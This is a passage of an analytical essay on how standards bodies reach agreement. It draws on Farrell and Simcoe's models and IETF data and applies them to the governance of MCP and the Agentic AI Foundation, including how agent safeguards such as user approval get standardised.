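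The committee takes twice as long but is worth more to both companies. It always succeeds in this example only because there is no deadline. In *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) found the same pattern in their model. The committee was slower, but it reached agreement more often and did better overall, even allowing for the delay.

They also found that a mixture, in which companies negotiate but can still ship on their own, did better than the committee alone. A company can end a stalemate by shipping, and the talks make the companies less likely to ship different formats. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes a similar logic in the IETF's "rough consensus and running code." The mixture has a drawback that the model doesn't include, though. Early deployment can settle a question before reviewers have answered it, as nearly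 happened with WebMCP's JavaScript version.

Farrell and Simcoe describe two other ways to make products compatible. A dominant company or large customer can impose a standard, which is fast but depends on that party's judgement and interests. Or someone can build a converter, so that nobody has to agree on a single format. A converter could translate one company's purchase label into the other's, but it could not supply a safeguard that one side lacks, such as proof that the user approved the order.

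### Waiting for the other side to give up

A committee may also choose a better proposal than the market would. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, modelled a committee in which two companies each sponsor a proposal and only the sponsor knows how good it is. The companies can't compromise or pay each other, so the contest lasts until one gives up. A company with a better proposal has more to gain from winning and waits longer, so the better proposal wins, but after a delay.

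The length of the delay depends on vested interest, which the economists define as *v* = (*W* − *L*) / *L*. Here *W* and *L* are the shares of a standard's value that go to the winner and the loser. If a proposal's quality *q* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and *r* is the yearly discount rate, their general formula gives the time at which a company gives up as:

*t* = −(*v* / *r*) ln(1 − *q*²)

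The contest ends when the company with the weaker proposal reaches its time. With a discount rate of 10%, the delays are:

| Winner's share compared with loser's | Weaker proposal has quality 0.5 | Weaker proposal has quality 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3 months | 1 year |
| 1.25 times | 9 months | 2.6 years |
| 2 times | 2.9 years | 10.2 years |

Agreement takes longest when both proposals are good, which is when choosing the better one matters least. If the winner and loser benefit equally, there is no delay.

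Farrell and Simcoe suggest giving a tie-breaking vote to a neutral participant, even one who can't tell which proposal is better. In their model, the best approach is often to let the companies compete for a while and then pick a proposal at random. A government deadline can have the same effect if the government is prepared to choose when time runs out. Rules that limit what the winner can charge for its patents also help, because they reduce each company's vested interest in winning.

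In real committees, a company may hold out for reasons other than quality. A large company can often go without a standard longer than a small one, so a waiting contest may favour the large company's proposal. Taking part is also expensive. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium to large corporate user spends $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins. A company with a product at stake has more reason to pay this than a company or charity that would only benefit from a good standard.

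### How commercial interests slowed the IETF

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Timothy Simcoe tested whether commercial conflict delays real standards. He collected 3,521 proposals that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was becoming a business. The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. The figures here come from the paper's 2010 draft.

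To measure commercial interest, Simcoe calculated the share of email domains ending in .com or .net on each working group's mailing list in the year before a proposal arrived. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. A high ratio suggests that companies expect the standard to affect their products.

Commercial groups might also have handled harder technical problems than academic groups, so comparing the two would have been misleading. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a control. These go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same working group, but the IETF doesn't endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them.

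Standards took an average of 774 days to reach their final revision, compared with 595 for the other documents. As commercial participation in a group rose, standards took longer, while the time for other documents hardly changed. In Simcoe's main estimate, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Commercial participation in the working groups rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months.

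The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he allowed for authors steering their proposals towards one type of document or the other. In one example of such steering, a protocol for finding devices on a local network went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before the IETF published it as an informational document. Email addresses are also only a rough guide to people's interests. But the effect appeared under all these methods, which is fairly convincing evidence that commercial conflict caused some of the delay.

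Simcoe also found longer delays for protocols close to applications, where companies were developing new products, than for the established protocols underneath. Most agent standards are also close to applications, and companies are still competing over how agents find tools, ask for approval and pay. The bodies setting these standards can therefore expect the kind of conflict that slowed the IETF.

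Standards bodies can get out of a deadlock by standardising only what everyone accepts. According to Farrell and Simcoe's survey, they often agree on a partial framework or leave options to each vendor. MCP's loose recommendation on human approval is a compromise of this kind. Such a compromise lets work continue on everything else but protects users unevenly.

### Who can block a decision?

Standards bodies differ in how much opposition it takes to stop a proposal:

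| Body | Who can propose | Who can block | How a dispute ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C | Anyone in a community group, but standards need a working group | Anyone can file a formal objection, which delays the decision | A council of elected and appointed W3C leaders decides |
| WHATWG | Anyone | Browser makers, by refusing to support a feature | The four companies on the Steering Group decide |
| IETF | Anyone | A substantial part of the working group | The group's chair judges whether rough consensus exists, and participants can appeal |
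| CA/Browser Forum | A member with two other members' endorsement | More than a third of the voting certificate authorities, or half of the voting browser makers | A vote |
| MCP | Anyone who finds a sponsor | Four of the eight core maintainers, or a veto by the lead maintainers | A vote, subject to that veto |

The W3C's rule gives small participants the most protection. A disability organisation with one representative can force a group to answer its objection, even if every browser maker disagrees. But a company can use the same right to delay work in order to protect its product. The council can overrule an objection and let the work proceed, which limits the delay.

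Rough consensus at the IETF means agreement among well over 51% of active participants, according to Simcoe, but there is no fixed threshold. The working group's chair has to decide whether the remaining objections are serious. Once the group has agreed, the Internet Engineering Steering Group, a panel of about 20 experienced participants, asks the whole IETF for comments and can send the proposal back. This review catches problems the working group missed, but it gives people another chance to object.

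Under the WHATWG's narrower test, a new feature generally needs support from the makers of at least two browser engines and no strong objection from the maker of another. Few specifications that pass will go unused, but a safeguard that inconveniences all the browser makers is unlikely to pass, however many users want it.

### A vote the browsers could ignore

In the CA/Browser Forum, certificate authorities and browser makers vote on the rules for website certificates. In April 2025, members agreed to shorten the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47, in stages ending in March 2029. Shorter lifetimes limit how long an attacker can use a stolen key. Twenty-five authorities and all four browser makers that voted supported the change, five authorities abstained, and none voted against.

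This agreement came only six months after Apple circulated its first draft, but an easier proposal had failed in 2019. That ballot would have cut the limit from 825 days to 398, and most of the authorities opposed it. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates with lives longer than 398 days, and other browser makers followed. The authorities had to shorten their certificates' lives anyway, because customers won't buy a certificate that a major browser rejects.

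By 2025 the authorities therefore knew that the browser makers could impose a limit without their agreement. Automatic renewal had also become common, which made short certificate lifetimes more practical. Both probably contributed to the result. The Forum gave the authorities a say in the timetable and four years to prepare, which they might not have had if Apple had acted alone.

Website operators have to renew the certificates, but they had no vote. The new limit changes little for a shop whose hosting company renews certificates automatically, but a hospital with old equipment that needs manual updates may face a lot of work. A body can reach agreement faster by leaving out the people who have to carry out its decisions, but it may then hear about their problems only after the vote.

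### The Agentic AI Foundation

On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), Anthropic donated MCP, the payments company Block donated its agent framework goose, and OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project.

Companies fund the foundation through membership fees. The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page lists these prices and rights:

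| Membership | Price for existing Linux Foundation members | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate candidates for a shared seat |
| Silver | $5,000–75,000, depending on size | None listed |
| Associate, for approved non-profits, universities and governments | Free | None, and no vote |

The Agentic AI Foundation had 190 members by May 2026 (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026). But only Platinum members have seats on the committee that reviews new projects, with one representative each. On a W3C mailing list, Melvin Carvalho said this looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, pointed out that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. However, the W3C lets people who pay nothing take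 part in community groups and object to decisions.

Only individuals can hold technical roles in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and they keep those roles if they change employers. Paying for a Platinum seat doesn't provide a vote on MCP itself. Six core maintainers and two lead maintainers vote on proposals. The lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can also veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to these governance rules, which then need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's project company.

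Most of this structure is older than the foundation. *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025) proposed it on 8 July 2025, and the project announced it on 31 July (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The donation in December moved MCP's legal home and funding to a shared organisation but left technical decisions with a small group. Its members also work for companies that use MCP, so they are not the neutral tie-breakers that Farrell and Simcoe had in mind.

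### How long MCP's proposals take

A proposal for MCP now goes through five main steps:

1. A working group agrees to sponsor it. Without a sponsor, the project closes the proposal after 180 days, though its author can revive it later.
2. The author builds a working prototype.
3. The core maintainers review the proposal during a set period before the next release.
4. They vote for seven days. More than half of all core maintainers must vote in favour, so if three of the eight are away, the other five must all agree.
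5. The author finishes the specification text. If the change affects how software behaves, someone must also write tests for it.

Model Context Protocol publishes the date each proposal was created but not the date it was decided, so the time from creation to release is only a rough measure of how long agreement took. The proposal to identify applications by a published file was created on 7 July 2025 and reached the specification that November. The proposal to let a server ask the user a question without keeping the connection open took almost six months, from February to July 2026, and the proposal to deprecate Roots took three and a half months.

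The average IETF standard in Simcoe's study took more than two years. This comparison somewhat overstates MCP's speed advantage, because these three are successful proposals and some were small, while the IETF's average covers entire protocols. MCP's developers could also borrow OAuth, which the IETF had spent years developing. Even so, a group of eight with a fixed voting period has clearly moved fast.

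The small size of MCP's core maintainer group has also become a limit. In their 2026 roadmap, MCP's maintainers called the full core review of every proposal "a bottleneck" and planned to let trusted working groups accept proposals in their own fields. The current guidelines let working groups sponsor proposals, but the core maintainers still vote on each one. MCP has also slowed its releases. The next version was due in December 2026 but is now planned for 30 March 2027, with a new release every six months after that. Developers will have to update their software less often, but a security rule that misses one review period may have to wait six months for the next.

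### What governments add

Governments can publish voluntary guidance, set conditions for what they buy, or pass laws. These differ mainly in what happens to a company that does nothing.

A company faces no direct penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, is not a regulator and can't fine a company for building an unsafe agent. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued guidance on agents. Such guidance can still act much like a neutral tie-breaker by giving competing companies a common text that none of them wrote. It can also become binding later if a law or contract refers to it.

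Purchasing rules affect companies that want the government's business. Farrell and Simcoe's survey cites a US policy that encourages federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies. Large private customers have similar power. Walmart helped settle the standard for radio tags on goods by committing to one specification. If a government bought only agents that wait for a person's approval before spending money, vendors would have a reason to build that feature, and might then offer it to everyone. The federal HTTPS order worked more directly, because the government was setting rules for its own websites.

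Laws can apply to companies that sell nothing to the government, but they often depend on standards for the technical detail. The European Union's AI Act sets general requirements, such as human oversight, for high-risk systems and leaves European standards bodies to work out how to meet them. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. These rules could apply to an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not to one that buys T-shirts.

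The European Commission asked for these standards by April 2025, and the standards bodies missed the deadline. The Act gave companies a strong reason to care about the standards, but it didn't make the technical questions easier, and it gave anyone whose existing methods might not qualify more to lose. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a deadline helps only if someone is ready to decide once it expires. The Act allows the Commission to adopt its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

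Their survey gives reasons for caution about governments taking that step. Officials may lack technical expertise, favour the companies they regulate or commit everyone to a design that soon becomes outdated. According to the survey, government involvement is least controversial where coordination brings large gains and the options are about equally good, as with choosing which side of the road to drive on. Most safeguards for agents do not yet fit that description, since developers still disagree about which ones work.

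### When everyone in the room agrees

Another limit of the waiting model is that it measures success by what the participating companies gain, and companies that make agents may share an interest that their users don't. For example, each extra approval prompt makes an agent slower. If five vendors were deciding how often agents should ask before spending money, they might quickly settle on "rarely". No vendor would lose to another, so there would be no vested interest in the model's sense and no delay.

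A contest between proposals also selects only from those that participants bring, so someone would have to suggest a stricter rule and keep supporting it. At the IETF, standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer than other standards in Simcoe's main estimate, which allows for ordinary publication delays. He attributes the difference to these authors having less to offer companies in return for their support. The people most likely to speak for users may therefore face the slowest process, and they have no vote in the Agentic AI Foundation.

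None of this shows that vendors have captured MCP. Its maintainers have repeatedly tightened the authorization rules, which made work for their own employers. They also have to publish their votes and reasons, so outsiders can see who opposed a safeguard. But the authorization rules mostly protect one company's accounts from another company's mistakes, which is protection both companies want. A rule that made every application wait for the user's approval would burden the vendors more, and waiting for approval is still only a recommendation.

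MCP's tests could help with part of this problem. Since 2026, a proposal that changes how software behaves has needed a test for each MUST and SHOULD in its text, or a written reason for omitting the test. That makes it harder for a company to claim support for a rule its product doesn't follow, but the tests can't be stricter than the specification.
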